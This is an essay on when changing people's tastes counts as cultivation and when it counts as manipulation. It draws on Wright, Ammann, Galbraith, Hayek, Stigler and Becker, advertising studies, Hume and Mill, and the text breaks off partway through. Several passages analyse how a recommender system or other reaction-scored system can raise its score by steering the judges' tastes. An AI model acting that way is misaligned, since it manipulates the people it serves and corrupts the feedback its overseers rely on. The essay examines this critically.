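# Cultivating taste and manipulating it: when may a system change the people who judge it?

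## How changing the judge can raise the score

A person's taste is their settled pattern of liking and discrimination in a domain such as music, wine or prose. Tastes change over a lifetime, and other people influence many of the changes. A piano teacher, a film critic or a friend with a large record collection may help someone enjoy what used to bore them, and people are usually grateful for it. Cults and some advertisers also change tastes, and most people condemn them for it. Cultivation is a legitimate change of taste. Manipulation is usually understood as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that most people find objectionable, although philosophers dispute the exact definition. Philosophers working in aesthetics and ethics study where the line between the two lies, and economists who study advertising have argued over it as well. Computer scientists now face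 the same question, because engineers build systems that learn from people's reactions and also affect them.

A judge is anyone whose reactions decide how well a work or a system has done. A comedian's judges are the people in the room, and a music app's are the subscribers who play a song through or skip it. If nothing else counts towards success, the comedian and the app have a reaction-defined objective, which is a goal measured only by how judges respond.

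### Approval as evidence, approval as the quality itself

A reviewer's approval of a mathematical proof is evidence that the proof is valid, but it doesn't make the proof valid. If she skipped a page, or the author bribed her, any gap in the argument is still there for the next reader to find. Being funny, by contrast, seems to consist in making people laugh. A joke that nobody has ever laughed at, or ever would, is hardly a good joke that audiences have overlooked.

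The contrast goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and only those, and disagree about which fact explains the other. Socrates thinks that the gods love an action because it is pious; Euthyphro thinks that it is pious because the gods love it. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains, puts it in a general form:

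x is F ↔ S judges that x is F, under certain conditions

Here x is an object, F a quality and S a person. The formula can hold for "square" and for "red" alike. A table is square whatever anyone thinks, and good observers notice that it is, so with shape the left side explains the right. With colour the explanation arguably runs the other way. Proofs belong with shape, jokes with colour. (Wright confines his own account to judgements, because he thinks amusement too thin a response to carry it. Jokes fall under the wider heading of response-dependence, a term from the philosopher Mark Johnston.)

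On Wright's account, something is red if it looks red "under certain conditions", which require the observer to have normal eyesight, pay attention and see the object in decent light. Similarly, someone could say that a joke is funny if it amuses a sober, attentive audience that speaks the language. That definition gives some protection against a comedian who gets the audience drunk, but much less against one who spends years changing what the audience finds funny, because there is no agreed list of conditions for a normal sense of humour. Defining the suitable audience as the one that laughs at good jokes would be circular, which Wright's account expressly rules out.

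The two kinds of approval fail differently when someone tampers with the judge. When an author bribes a reviewer, a second reviewer can expose the fraud. But if a comedian has changed the whole public's sense of humour, a second audience will laugh as well, and on the plainest reading of the formula the joke really has become funnier. Most things people make are judged in both ways. A history book has to be accurate, which a rival historian can check, and it also has to hold a reader's attention.

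### Two routes to a higher score

A comedian who wants more laughter can write better jokes or influence the audience. Influencing the audience can be simple. In the third experiment of *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, participants rated how funny jokes were after each joke had drawn either laughter or a neutral response. They rated jokes followed by laughter as funnier. The statistical model, which allowed for differences between the jokes, estimated the effect at 0.31, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.42. Whether participants were free to laugh or told to suppress it made a smaller difference of 0.14, with an interval that just touched zero. The laughter changed people's reactions, which is less than changing their taste, since a laughter track can raise an evening's ratings without changing anyone's sense of humour.

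Lasting change is a bigger undertaking, and some writers have considered it their proper work. Coleridge held that an original writer has to create the taste by which readers will enjoy his work, and Wordsworth agreed. The Marginalian's *Wordsworth on Genius and the Creative Responsibility of Elevating Taste* (2018) reprints a passage from Wordsworth's 1815 essay, which says that "to create taste is to call forth and bestow power". In his account, readers must exert themselves, and the poet gives them the strength to do it. A poet with hostile critics has an obvious interest in believing that readers need improving, and a bad poet could adopt the theory just as easily. Still, most people admire the ambition Wordsworth describes, which is to change the judges.

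Machine-learning researchers have worked out the bookkeeping for a neighbouring problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey research on predictions that alter what they predict. A video site that expects a visitor to like a clip displays it prominently, and the visitor becomes likelier to watch. Write φ for the model that the site runs now and θ for one it might run instead. D(φ) and D(θ) are the data that people generate under each, and Risk is the average error, so that low is good. Then:

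Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this a tautology, which it is, but it separates two ways to predict well. The term outside the bracket is the new model's error on people as they currently are, and a site lowers it by learning about them. The bracket is the change in error as people themselves change, and a site lowers it by steering them. The survey makes the point for prediction error. *Performative Power* (2022) adds that the distinction applies to optimization objectives in general, and it carries over to approval without difficulty. Let S(w, j) be the average score that judges with taste j give to work w. A maker starts with work w₀ and judges j₀ and ends with work w₁ and judges j₁. The total gain is:

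S(w₁, j₁) − S(w₀, j₀) = [S(w₁, j₀) − S(w₀, j₀)] + [S(w₁, j₁) − S(w₁, j₀)]

The first bracketed term is the gain from better work, by the old judges' standards, and the second is the gain from changed judges.

Suppose that a comedian's show averages 5 out of 10 one year and 8 the next. Perhaps she rewrote it, and last year's audience would also have given the new show 8. Or perhaps she changed hardly a line, and last year's audience would still have given it 5, but a year of her podcast has altered what her followers laugh at. The scores are the same in either case. To tell the two cases apart, she would need S(w₁, j₀), the old judges' score for the new work, but once the judges have changed, nobody is left to give it. She could estimate it by playing the show to people who had never heard the podcast. But a good estimate would only tell her how much of the gain came from the change in the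 audience. The closing bracket, which measures that part of the gain, doesn't distinguish cultivated taste, as in Wordsworth's readers, from manipulated taste, as in a cult's recruits.

Asking the same audience again does not help either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a performatively stable model as one that no alternative beats on the data that the model itself brings about:

θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ

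A site at a stable point can collect fresh data, retrain, and find nothing to correct, even if a quite different model would do better once people had adjusted to it. Researchers have compared stable points to echo chambers. The model with the lowest error after people have responded to it always does at least as well as any stable one, because its designer has taken the response into account. Similarly, a maker who correctly predicts and plans for their own influence on the judges will score at least as high on approval as one who keeps adapting to the judges' current tastes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of this research, notes that firms with enough power over a population can steer people towards outcomes that earn the firm more. Such firms therefore have a commercial reason to use that power.

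### Three people who came to love jazz

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that some changes in what people value are legitimate and others are not. In her examples, the outcome is the same but the way it came about differs.

Daniel does not care for jazz. He went to a concert with a friend who loves it and was so bored that he slept through part of the evening. Still, he suspects the music has something valuable in it that he has not yet grasped, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to pay attention. Gradually the music starts to sound different to him, and in the end he loves it as his friend does.

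Elsa has no feeling for jazz at the start either. She joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz and uses coercive persuasion, including psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs, until all its members love jazz. Elsa may have chosen freely to attend her first meetings, but the persuasion that followed worked by exploiting her psychological make-up.

Finley has no opinion about jazz. A recommender system, the software that picks what a video platform shows next, shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

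Ammann expects nearly everyone to find Daniel's change unobjectionable and Elsa's objectionable, but she does not firmly place Finley's with either. Finley had no inkling to follow up and passively watched whatever videos came along. The platform chose them more to earn revenue than to broaden Finley's horizons, and such platforms can foster compulsive use. But nobody drugged Finley or broke down Finley's resistance.

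All three now love jazz, so a survey or a count of ticket sales would not distinguish them. If Daniel's case and Elsa's differ morally, the difference lies either in the process or in something about the result that these measures miss. Ammann looks to the process, because a change of values also changes the standards by which a person would assess it. Daniel would now call those weeks of listening well spent, though he might have called them a waste before. Ammann therefore asks whether the change came about in an acceptable way, much as political philosophers ask whether a government came to power legitimately without first asking whether its policies are good. Her criterion is self-determination, together with the ability to correct course along the way. The difference could also lie in the result. Daniel and Elsa would both say "I love jazz", but Daniel may mean that he can now hear a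 soloist leave the tune and find a way back to it, while Elsa means that she feels a glow whenever a saxophone starts.

### Why neither simple rule works

Forbidding makers and systems from changing anyone's taste would avoid the need to draw the line, but it would stop the music teacher as well as the cult. The rule would probably also be impossible to obey, because a platform has to show its users something, and what it shows may change their taste. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that behaviour shapes preference as well as the other way round, so getting people to do something new may also change what they want.

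Ammann also argues that blocking legitimate change is itself a harm. She grants that a change can be permissible without anyone being at fault for preventing it. But most accounts of freedom would condemn a society that systematically or arbitrarily stopped people from setting out as Daniel did, whether they understand freedom as protection from arbitrary power or as the capacity to shape one's own life. She adds John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

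A system can obstruct value change without prohibiting anything. Ammann borrows the idea of value collapse from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Once people express a value as an explicit measure, they focus on the measure and stop noticing what it leaves out. A student who pursues a grade average may lose sight of curiosity, and so be unable to see that the average was a poor stand-in. Ammann's example for AI is George, who asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant optimises for the values George already has, or for making him predictable, he will seldom meet anything that he might have learned to love. The argument rests on plausible cases, not measurements, and Ammann says that explicit measures only tend to narrow attention and have real uses. But it is consistent with *Performative Power*, which observes that a firm scored on predictive accuracy can steer people towards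 more predictable behaviour. Keeping their tastes fixed is one way to do that. The abstract of *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper that makes the same case as Ammann, calls for AI systems that neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change.

The opposite rule would accept any change of taste that leaves the judge content. Elsa is content, and she may raise the score the most of the three, since a devotee applauds everything and Daniel, who has learned to tell a good solo from a dull one, does not. A defender of the rule could say that Elsa was wronged by the drugs and the coercion, which are wrong whatever their purpose, and not by the change in her taste. This defence has some force, but it gives no grounds for objecting to influence that changes people thoroughly without assaulting them, and a maker whose objective is defined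 by people's reactions has every reason to look for such influence.

People also have higher-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they should change. Someone with a prejudice may want to be rid of it, and Daniel wanted to become a person who loves jazz. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences about what one's preferences should be from preferences about how they should form, and they hold that the second kind matters even when the first is satisfied. If a cult drugged a woman into loving jazz, she might be glad that she loves it but still object to how it happened.

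Several tests promise to do better than the two simple rules:

- A want has a weaker claim to satisfaction if the party that profits from satisfying it also created it.
- A change of taste is an improvement if the person can now perceive differences that used to escape them.
- It is legitimate if the person was working towards it, for the sake of a value they had so far only glimpsed.
- It is legitimate if the person approves, on reflection, of the new taste or of how they came by it.
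- The influence has to work through the person's capacity to weigh reasons, and must not bypass it.
- Whoever exerts the influence must be able to do so openly.
- The person must be able to stop the change, or to go back.

Daniel does well on all of these tests. Elsa fails most of them, though a cult could pass some by making sure she approves of her conversion on reflection, or by telling recruits beforehand exactly what it meant to do to them. Finley's results are mixed. Finley was not working towards anything, and the platform profits from the new appetite, but Finley can close the app and, after all those concerts and books, may well hear more in the music than before.

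## Galbraith and Hayek on wants created by those who satisfy them

Economists usually count it as a gain when a business supplies something people want, and they seldom ask where the want came from. Galbraith (1958) argued in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, that they have to ask. He thought a company that makes both a product and the desire for it cannot cite the desire as proof that the product was worth making. His argument began a long-running dispute about whether a want has a weaker claim to satisfaction when the party that profits from it also created it.

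### Galbraith's argument

John Kenneth Galbraith was attacking the belief that a rich country should still put the production of more consumer goods ahead of most other aims. His argument has four steps:

1. The case for more production rests on the urgency of the wants that it satisfies.
2. A want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it. Above all, the process of producing the goods must not have created it.
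3. As a society grows richer, production creates more and more of the wants that it satisfies.
4. The urgency of those wants therefore cannot justify the production.

Galbraith illustrates the second step with a story about a man attacked every morning by demons that fill him with a passion, sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. Other people would have every reason to help him find the goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

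Galbraith says that wants may have bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins and that a society can still have an admirable case for satisfying them. He thinks the case fails only when satisfying the wants creates them. He compares someone who praises production for meeting such wants to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel is turning.

Production creates wants passively when people copy one another, as when a family buys a new car and the neighbours then want one too. It creates wants actively through advertising and salesmanship, whose central function, according to Galbraith, is to give people new desires. He thought that a modern business treats spending to create demand for its product as no less important than spending to make it. A later edition of his book puts total advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion, though he acknowledges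 that not all of it went towards creating wants.

Galbraith calls this dependence of wants on the process that satisfies them the dependence effect. He concludes that people may be no better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one. Suppose a family has ten wants and can satisfy eight. Industry then persuades the family to want three new products, and the family buys them. It now satisfies eleven of its thirteen wants. An economist who counts satisfied wants will report a gain of three, but the family still has two unmet wants.

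### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek, an economist and leading critic of socialism, accepted much of Galbraith's description but denied that the conclusion follows. In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), he says that people's innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that they learn to want everything else because they see others enjoying it. He argues that if a want were unimportant because it was learned, the whole cultural achievement of humanity would be unimportant.

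Hayek's main example is literature. Nobody wanted novels before anyone had written one, so production created the demand. He says that his own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow did not originate with him. Schools try to give children a taste for literature and even employ writers to do it. Some pupils may love poetry only because of their teachers' efforts, and Hayek sees no reason to think less of that love.

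This refutes the claim that an important want must originate with the person who has it. It also somewhat weakens Galbraith's narrower claim about wants that come from the process of satisfying them. A school might pay a poet to read to its pupils, and she might later sell them her books. She would have created the want and profited from it, but poetry may still be one of the best things in the pupils' lives. If Galbraith meant that every want of this kind is worthless, the poet is a counterexample.

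But Galbraith is more persuasive if we read him as asking for a further reason to value what people have been taught to want. Hayek gives one for poetry when he calls works of art the highest products of human endeavour, which does not depend on whether the pupils want any. Without some such reason, he could say only that the pupils now want poems and can get them, which is equally true of the man with the demons and his orange squash. When a seller has created a want, the fact that people have it is poor evidence that satisfying it makes their lives better, although other evidence may show that it does. The same is true of the higher scores that the comedian earned after her podcast had changed her audience's sense of humour.

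Some recent historians of economics think that Hayek's criticism doesn't apply to Galbraith at all. On their reading, Galbraith always held that wants are products of social life, and he ranked them by urgency, so that a first house matters more than a second car regardless of where either desire came from. Galbraith's acceptance that wants can have bizarre and frivolous origins supports this reading. But he also said that an individual's urgent wants must be "original with himself", and Hayek was entitled to take that statement at face value.

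Others have suggested that a contrived want is a mistake about what one prefers. An advertisement leads a buyer to expect something the product will not deliver. This reading makes Galbraith's argument useful to people who favour redistribution. If the rich spend much of their money on such mistakes, a government can give some of it to the poor without comparing one person's pleasure with another's. However, people can be mistaken about their preferences only if they have settled preferences independent of advertising, and Galbraith doubted that they do.

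Hayek also objected to the conclusion about the economy. He recalled Europeans who went without enough food to dress respectably. They may have spent their money unwisely, but nobody would infer that they had more income than they needed. In the same way, he argued, advertisers may talk people into foolish purchases while those people still have serious needs that more production could meet. This is a good answer to the claim that a rich society has run out of uses for more goods, but it leaves open whether the foolish purchases did the buyers any good.

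### How far the reply depends on competition

Hayek's other objection concerns the power of producers. He complains that Galbraith, by calling wants the "fruits" of production or "dependent on" it, hints that producers determine what people want but never says so. Hayek says that all producers try to influence consumers, but how far any one of them succeeds depends on what the others do and on many other influences. He concedes that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity". This part of the reply therefore rests on a factual claim about markets, and it would fail wherever one party did have that much power.

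Galbraith later made a claim that was easier to criticize. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he wrote that General Motors, which then made about half of America's cars, set the fashion in car design rather than following it. The economist David Henderson points out in Econlib's biographical entry on Galbraith that by 2005 the company's share of the American market had fallen to less than half of what it was when Galbraith wrote. General Motors evidently could not make people keep wanting its cars.

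But many of the customers it lost bought cars from somebody else. Competition among car makers affects which car a person wants, but gives none of them a reason to recommend the bus. Hayek himself says that the "joint but uncoordinated efforts" of producers are one element of the environment that shapes people's wants. If those efforts all encourage the same kind of purchase, consumers will have plenty of brands to choose from but hear little from anyone who thinks they should buy none. Galbraith argued similarly in *Economics as a System of Belief* (1970) that producers do not need complete control over consumers, as long as consumers' behaviour broadly suits what producers need.

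Hayek believed that people would have some protection even if each were exposed to only one producer, because the example of their fellow consumers would soon outweigh that producer's influence. This works if the other consumers have been listening to different producers, but if they have all been listening to the same one, their example adds to the pressure. Elsa, whom a cult drugged and coerced into loving jazz, is in this second position, because the cult works on her directly and every member she meets has already given in. A schoolchild, by contrast, has parents, friends and a public library as well as a literature teacher.

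The number of independent influences on a person is therefore worth checking, and an outsider can check it without deciding whether jazz or poetry is valuable. But this number alone cannot distinguish cultivation from manipulation. A piano teacher in a remote village may be a pupil's only source of music, and that alone does not make her teaching manipulative.

### Stigler and Becker on fixed tastes

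The University of Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker denied that the argument needed to mention changes of taste. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They admitted that nobody can prove this directly, but defended it as a working assumption that explains more than the assumption that tastes vary, because an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste has stopped looking for causes.

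Music is an awkward case for them. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that people don't buy musical enjoyment ready-made. They produce it themselves, out of their time and their skill as listeners. Write M for the amount of music appreciation that a person produces in period j, t for the time they give to music, and S for their "music capital", which is the training and experience that help them appreciate it:

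Mⱼ = M(tⱼ, Sⱼ)

Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ)

The second line states that music capital depends on how much the person has appreciated in the past and on their education, E. If past appreciation increases the capital, Stigler and Becker call music a beneficial addiction. The cost of producing one more unit of appreciation is then:

costⱼ = w / MPⱼ − Aⱼ

Here w is the hourly wage, which measures what an hour is worth, and MP is the extra appreciation that another hour of listening yields. A is the value of the time that today's listening will save in future by making the person a better listener. Suppose a beginner needs two hours to get as much from a symphony as an experienced listener gets in half an hour. Leaving A aside, the same enjoyment costs the beginner four times as much. As the beginner's skill grows, the cost falls, so the beginner consumes more. On this account, Daniel's taste stayed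 the same during the weeks of concerts in which he trained himself to enjoy jazz, while he became more efficient at producing something he had wanted all along.

Some evidence links skill with breadth of taste. *Demand* (2011), a chapter on the economics of the arts, cites Italian survey data in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians kept to popular music. But the survey doesn't show whether the musical activity or the broad taste came first, and people with broad tastes may be more likely to take up an instrument.

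Stigler and Becker treat heroin as the reverse of music. Each dose reduces the user's stock of capital for producing euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin as use continues. The user may take more of the drug and still feel less euphoria. This neatly separates heroin from music without asking whether either desire came from outside. But "harmful" here means only that the capital shrinks. Stigler and Becker add that users who accurately foresaw the consequences would be worse off if someone prevented them from using heroin. Their distinction also doesn't depend on how a person started. If a cult's rituals made its members steadily better at feeling rapture, rapture would count as a beneficial addiction, whatever the cult had done to recruit them.

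They answer Galbraith by treating advertising in the same way. People who buy jewellery may really be after prestige. Let x be the amount of jewellery, p its price and Z the prestige it produces. Advertising, A in this formula, affects how much prestige the buyer expects from each piece:

Z = g(A) · x

price of a unit of prestige = p / g(A)

If a necklace costs $100 and a campaign raises g from 1 to 2, the price of a unit of prestige falls from $100 to $50. The buyer then wants more jewellery, although their taste for prestige has not changed.

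The same formula covers honest and dishonest advertising. Stigler and Becker say that the buyer's knowledge may be "real or fancied", and that the buyer may be right or wrong to expect more from the product. They replace Galbraith's question of who created the want with the question of whether the buyer's belief is true. In some cases that is clearly the better question. Stigler and Becker point out that people who don't know that berries contain vitamin C will not eat them to prevent scurvy. These people may need the berries urgently, and somebody still has to tell them so. The example counts against Galbraith's view that it is a sign of a weak want if advertising can create it, which he based on the fact that nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

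Prestige is a harder case. A necklace may confer prestige because the campaign has impressed the buyer's friends as well. The buyer is then right to believe that it confers prestige, but the advertiser made that belief true. Checking the facts will not show whether the buyer has gained anything, just as trying a comedian's jokes on a second audience will not reveal that he has changed the whole public's sense of humour.

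Stigler and Becker also derive a result that is in tension with Hayek's trust in competition. In their model, the more easily buyers can get the same satisfaction from other products, the more a firm earns from extra advertising. They assume that a firm can set its product apart in buyers' minds however many substitutes there are, and note that the result might fail otherwise. If the result holds, competition gives every firm a stronger reason to try to influence people, though it may limit how far each one succeeds.

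According to an article in Mises Daily, published by an institute in Hayek's Austrian tradition of economics, Stigler and Becker have defined changes of taste out of existence. If someone liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, most people would say that their taste has changed. The objection is fair. Stigler and Becker's redescription is useful for predicting what people will buy, but it is less useful for judging influence, because under it Daniel's training and Elsa's conversion are both changes in capital or information.

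### Does persuasive advertising override autonomy?

Philosophers of business took up the dispute by asking whether advertisers violate people's autonomy, meaning their ability to govern their own choices. Many of them encountered it in Tom Beauchamp and Norman Bowie's anthology *Ethical Theory and Business*, which printed Galbraith and Hayek together. Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, cites both from that book and tentatively sides with the advertisers. He considers subliminal messages, constant repetition and puffery, which uses fanciful claims to link a product with desires for things like sex or power. One of his examples is a lipstick from "east of the sun".

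Robert Arrington starts from Hayek's point that a desire can be a person's own even if it came from outside. His desire to hear Satie's music, for example, was his own even when it was new. He says a desire is foreign to someone when they disown it, as a kleptomaniac may disown the urge to steal. He thinks people accept most of the desires they get from advertising, and his evidence is that he often buys the same product again without regret. But he admits that he usually buys a bottle of one steak sauce because its commercial ran so often, and that he disowns his desire for it.

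Arrington also denies that such purchases are usually irrational or compulsive. A buyer who wants to feel fashionable and gets that feeling from a heavily advertised shirt has received what the advertisement promised. Someone who buys a sports car knowing their family will go hungry because of it is acting compulsively, but few buyers are.

Arrington's argument rests mainly on his definition of control. He says that one person controls another if they intend the other to act in a certain way, their intention brings the action about, and they intend to make sure that every necessary condition of the action is met. A brainwasher tries to arrange all the conditions, while a good teacher provides information and leaves the rest to the student's own interests. Arrington compares advertisers to the teacher because they appeal to desires people already have, such as those for youth or adventure.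 In a footnote, he concedes that advertisers who intentionally moulded people's basic desires would be controlling them.

This definition is too lenient. A cult recruiter who preys on lonely students relies on a desire for company that the students already have, so by Arrington's criteria the recruiter merely influences them. Beauchamp treats influence as a matter of degree, with manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, which leaves room for objectionable influence that falls short of control. Arrington also gives no figures for his claim that advertisers seldom violate autonomy, arguing instead from examples and his own shopping.

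Arrington also dismisses the philosopher David Braybrooke too quickly. Braybrooke had argued that consumers might want quite different things if they had better information and more options, and if advertisers had not muddled their feelings about cars with their feelings about sex. Arrington replies that everyone would want different things in a different world, and that people in a tropical paradise would not even want shelter. But moving to the tropics removes the need for shelter, whereas learning the truth about a product may show that the buyer never had a good reason to want it.

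Roger Crisp (1987) argues in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* that Arrington sets the standard for autonomy too low. He claims that persuasive advertising causes desires in a way that removes the possibility of decision. The paper, which appears in the anthology section *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*, edited by Vaidya, opens with two purchases. In the first, Crisp reads about a clothes sale and buys a jacket there because he likes its colour and style. In the second, a cinema in New Jersey flashes advertisements for ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and sales rise in the interval. Nobody forces the cinema-goers to buy ice cream or stops them from buying it, but Crisp denies that they have made a genuine decision.

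Crisp's ice cream example is vivid but weak evidence. The market researcher James Vicary, who made the best-known claim of this kind about a New Jersey cinema, later admitted that he had too little data for it to mean anything. Even if the story were true, Crisp would still need to explain why puffery and repetition belong in the same category, since people can notice both, dismiss them and decide not to buy the lipstick. His jacket example is more useful. He wanted the jacket for features it had, and he could have looked at it and changed his mind.

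The philosopher John Waide accepts Arrington's conclusion about autonomy but still condemns much advertising. He objects to advertisers who associate a product with friendship or the esteem of others when the product seldom provides either. He judges such advertising by the virtues and vices it involves. If Waide is right, advertising can be wrong even when it leaves people's autonomy intact.

### How much television advertising changes what people buy

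Galbraith and Crisp both assume that advertising is powerful. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) tested this assumption for 288 established brands of consumer packaged goods, such as soft drinks. They combined records of television advertising from 2010 to 2014 with weekly sales from 12,671 American stores.

Companies advertise most where and when people are already inclined to buy, so a simple comparison makes the advertising look more effective than it is. To address this, Shapiro and colleagues relied on how companies buy airtime. Companies buy much of it months ahead and in bulk, and the price and availability of the rest vary between local markets, so the exact week in which an advertisement runs in a particular city is partly a matter of chance. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between stores, for seasons and for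 national trends, and attributed any remaining association between advertising and sales to the advertising. They counted effects for up to a year after broadcast.

They report elasticities, the percentage change in sales for a 1 per cent increase in advertising. The median was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. At the median, a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1 per cent more. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 7 per cent were significantly negative. The median was about twice as high before the researchers adjusted for where and when companies advertise. As a check, they compared stores on either side of the borders between television markets, where similar shoppers see different amounts of advertising, and got a median of 0.0136.

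These effects are much smaller than those in earlier research. Reviews of published studies had reported average long-run elasticities above 0.15, perhaps in part because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. Experiments from the 1980s that randomly varied the advertising households received found an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products.

More than 80 per cent of the brands would have made more money by cancelling an average week of advertising. Only about a third earned a positive return on their whole schedule, although the margins of error on that figure are wide. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that some managers overestimate the effect of advertising and that others would put their careers at risk by finding out its true effect.

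This is strong evidence for Hayek's view that a single producer cannot determine what people want, at least for established brands advertising on television. It is weaker evidence against Galbraith, who was especially interested in new products. He thought they could not succeed without a campaign to arouse interest in them, and Shapiro and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new products. Their method also removes anything that affects the whole country at once. If decades of advertising by every soft-drink company had taught Americans to drink something sweet with lunch, comparing one week with the next in the same city would not detect it. Economists who have looked at the whole economy disagree about whether advertising raises total consumption or merely follows it. And none of these figures measures emulation, the other half of the dependence effect, in which people want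 a new car because a neighbour has one, without any advertising.

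## Cultivation as learning to perceive more

A successful soft-drink campaign gets people to buy more of the drink, but it doesn't make them better at tasting it. A good wine course does make people better at tasting wine, and they may come to like bottles they would once have left unfinished. Many philosophers of art have thought that educating taste is legitimate because it improves perception in this way. The pupil learns to notice what was already in the work, and the new liking follows from that. Someone who holds this view asks what the person can now hear, see or taste, and need not ask, as Galbraith did, who created the want. For example, Daniel can now follow a jazz solo, while Elsa may only feel a glow.

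### Hume's true judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of this view in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume thought that beauty is a feeling in the observer, not a quality of objects, which seems to make everyone's taste equally good. But he also thought it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton. He reconciled these beliefs by saying that some qualities in objects are naturally suited to produce the feeling of beauty, and that people differ in how well they detect those qualities.

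He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen give their opinion of a large cask of wine. One thinks it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other thinks it good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume calls what the kinsmen have delicacy of taste, the ability to pick out every ingredient in a mixture and let nothing escape. (Strictly, neither man qualifies, since the one who tasted leather missed the iron and the other missed the leather.)

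The key confirms the kinsmen's verdict without relying on anyone else's reaction to the wine. Books and paintings offer no such physical evidence, so Hume suggests that the critic find a principle the doubter already accepts from simpler examples and show that it applies to the disputed work as well. Suppose a listener agrees that a hymn becomes more tense when its last chord arrives late, but hears nothing of interest in a long passage from a symphony. If a teacher can show that the passage delays its last chord in the same way, the listener has some reason to think they missed something.

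Delicacy is one of five marks of a true judge, and Hume explains what goes wrong when a critic lacks any of them:

- A critic without delicacy notices only the most obvious qualities of a work.
- A critic without practice has a confused first impression and cannot say which parts are good. Hume recommends reading any important work more than once, partly because a florid style can please at first and soon become tiresome.
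- A critic who has made no comparisons admires crude work, since even the crudest painting has some bright colour and some likeness to its subject.
- A critic with prejudices responds to the author as a friend or a rival, or blames a foreign work for not suiting local manners.
- A critic without good sense cannot grasp how the parts of a work fit together or whether they serve its purpose.

Hume takes the joint verdict of people with all five marks as the standard of taste. A teacher can supply practice and comparison and can help a pupil notice prejudices, so the marks also show which changes make someone a better judge. Elsa's cult has given her a strong prejudice in favour of jazz. If it lets her hear only jazz, it has also deprived her of comparison. By Hume's criteria she has become a worse judge, even though she applauds more than she used to.

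The standard may be circular, because we might recognize good judges only by their liking for good works. Hume replies that whether someone has good sense and a delicate imagination, free from prejudice, is a question of fact that people can argue about like any other. This is convincing for practice and comparison, since anyone can find out what a critic has read, but less convincing for delicacy. Hume says the best way to identify delicacy is to appeal to models that many nations and ages have agreed to admire, so the check still depends on people's reactions.

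Hume does at least choose reactions that would be hard to rig. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased readers in Paris and London, under different governments and religions. Authority or prejudice may make a bad poet fashionable for a while, Hume says, but foreigners and later generations will see his faults. No single maker could have influenced all those readers. But schools in Paris and London taught Homer partly because the Romans had admired him, so the judgments were less independent than they look.

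Hume also describes changes of taste that are not improvements. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, because temperament changes with age. Hume finds none of these preferences blameworthy and sees no standard by which to rank them. The reader may perceive no more at fifty than before, so a change of taste can be acceptable without better perception.

### Mill's competent judge

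The story of the key shows that the kinsmen perceived more than other people, but not that they got more out of the wine. They may well have enjoyed it less. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed judging which of two pleasures is more valuable by asking people who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel a moral duty to, he counted that pleasure as the more valuable. Mill thought this held even when the preferred pleasure brought more discontent with it. He expected that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even a satisfied one.

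The test appears to favour trained taste. Daniel knows what evenings were like before he could follow jazz, whereas people who have never learned to follow it know only one side. But Mill has in mind a judge who is still equally capable of both pleasures, and training may take one of them away. A wine expert may remember enjoying cheap wine as a student but no longer be able to enjoy it. Mill noticed that people also lose the capacity for higher pleasures, through lack of time or opportunity, and he did not count their later preference for lower ones as evidence. By the same reasoning, he would have to disregard experts who have lost the capacity for simple pleasures, which might leave him with few judges.

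Elsa's case is also a difficulty for Mill's test. She has lived with and without jazz, and she strongly prefers life with it. Mill could say that she isn't competent because the cult has left her unable to enjoy anything else. But if she still enjoys other things, he would have to look at how the cult produced her preference, which his test doesn't cover because it assumes that nobody has tampered with the judges.

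### What a critic does

Hume says many people who perceive beauty only faintly can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out. Two twentieth-century philosophers tried to explain how this works.

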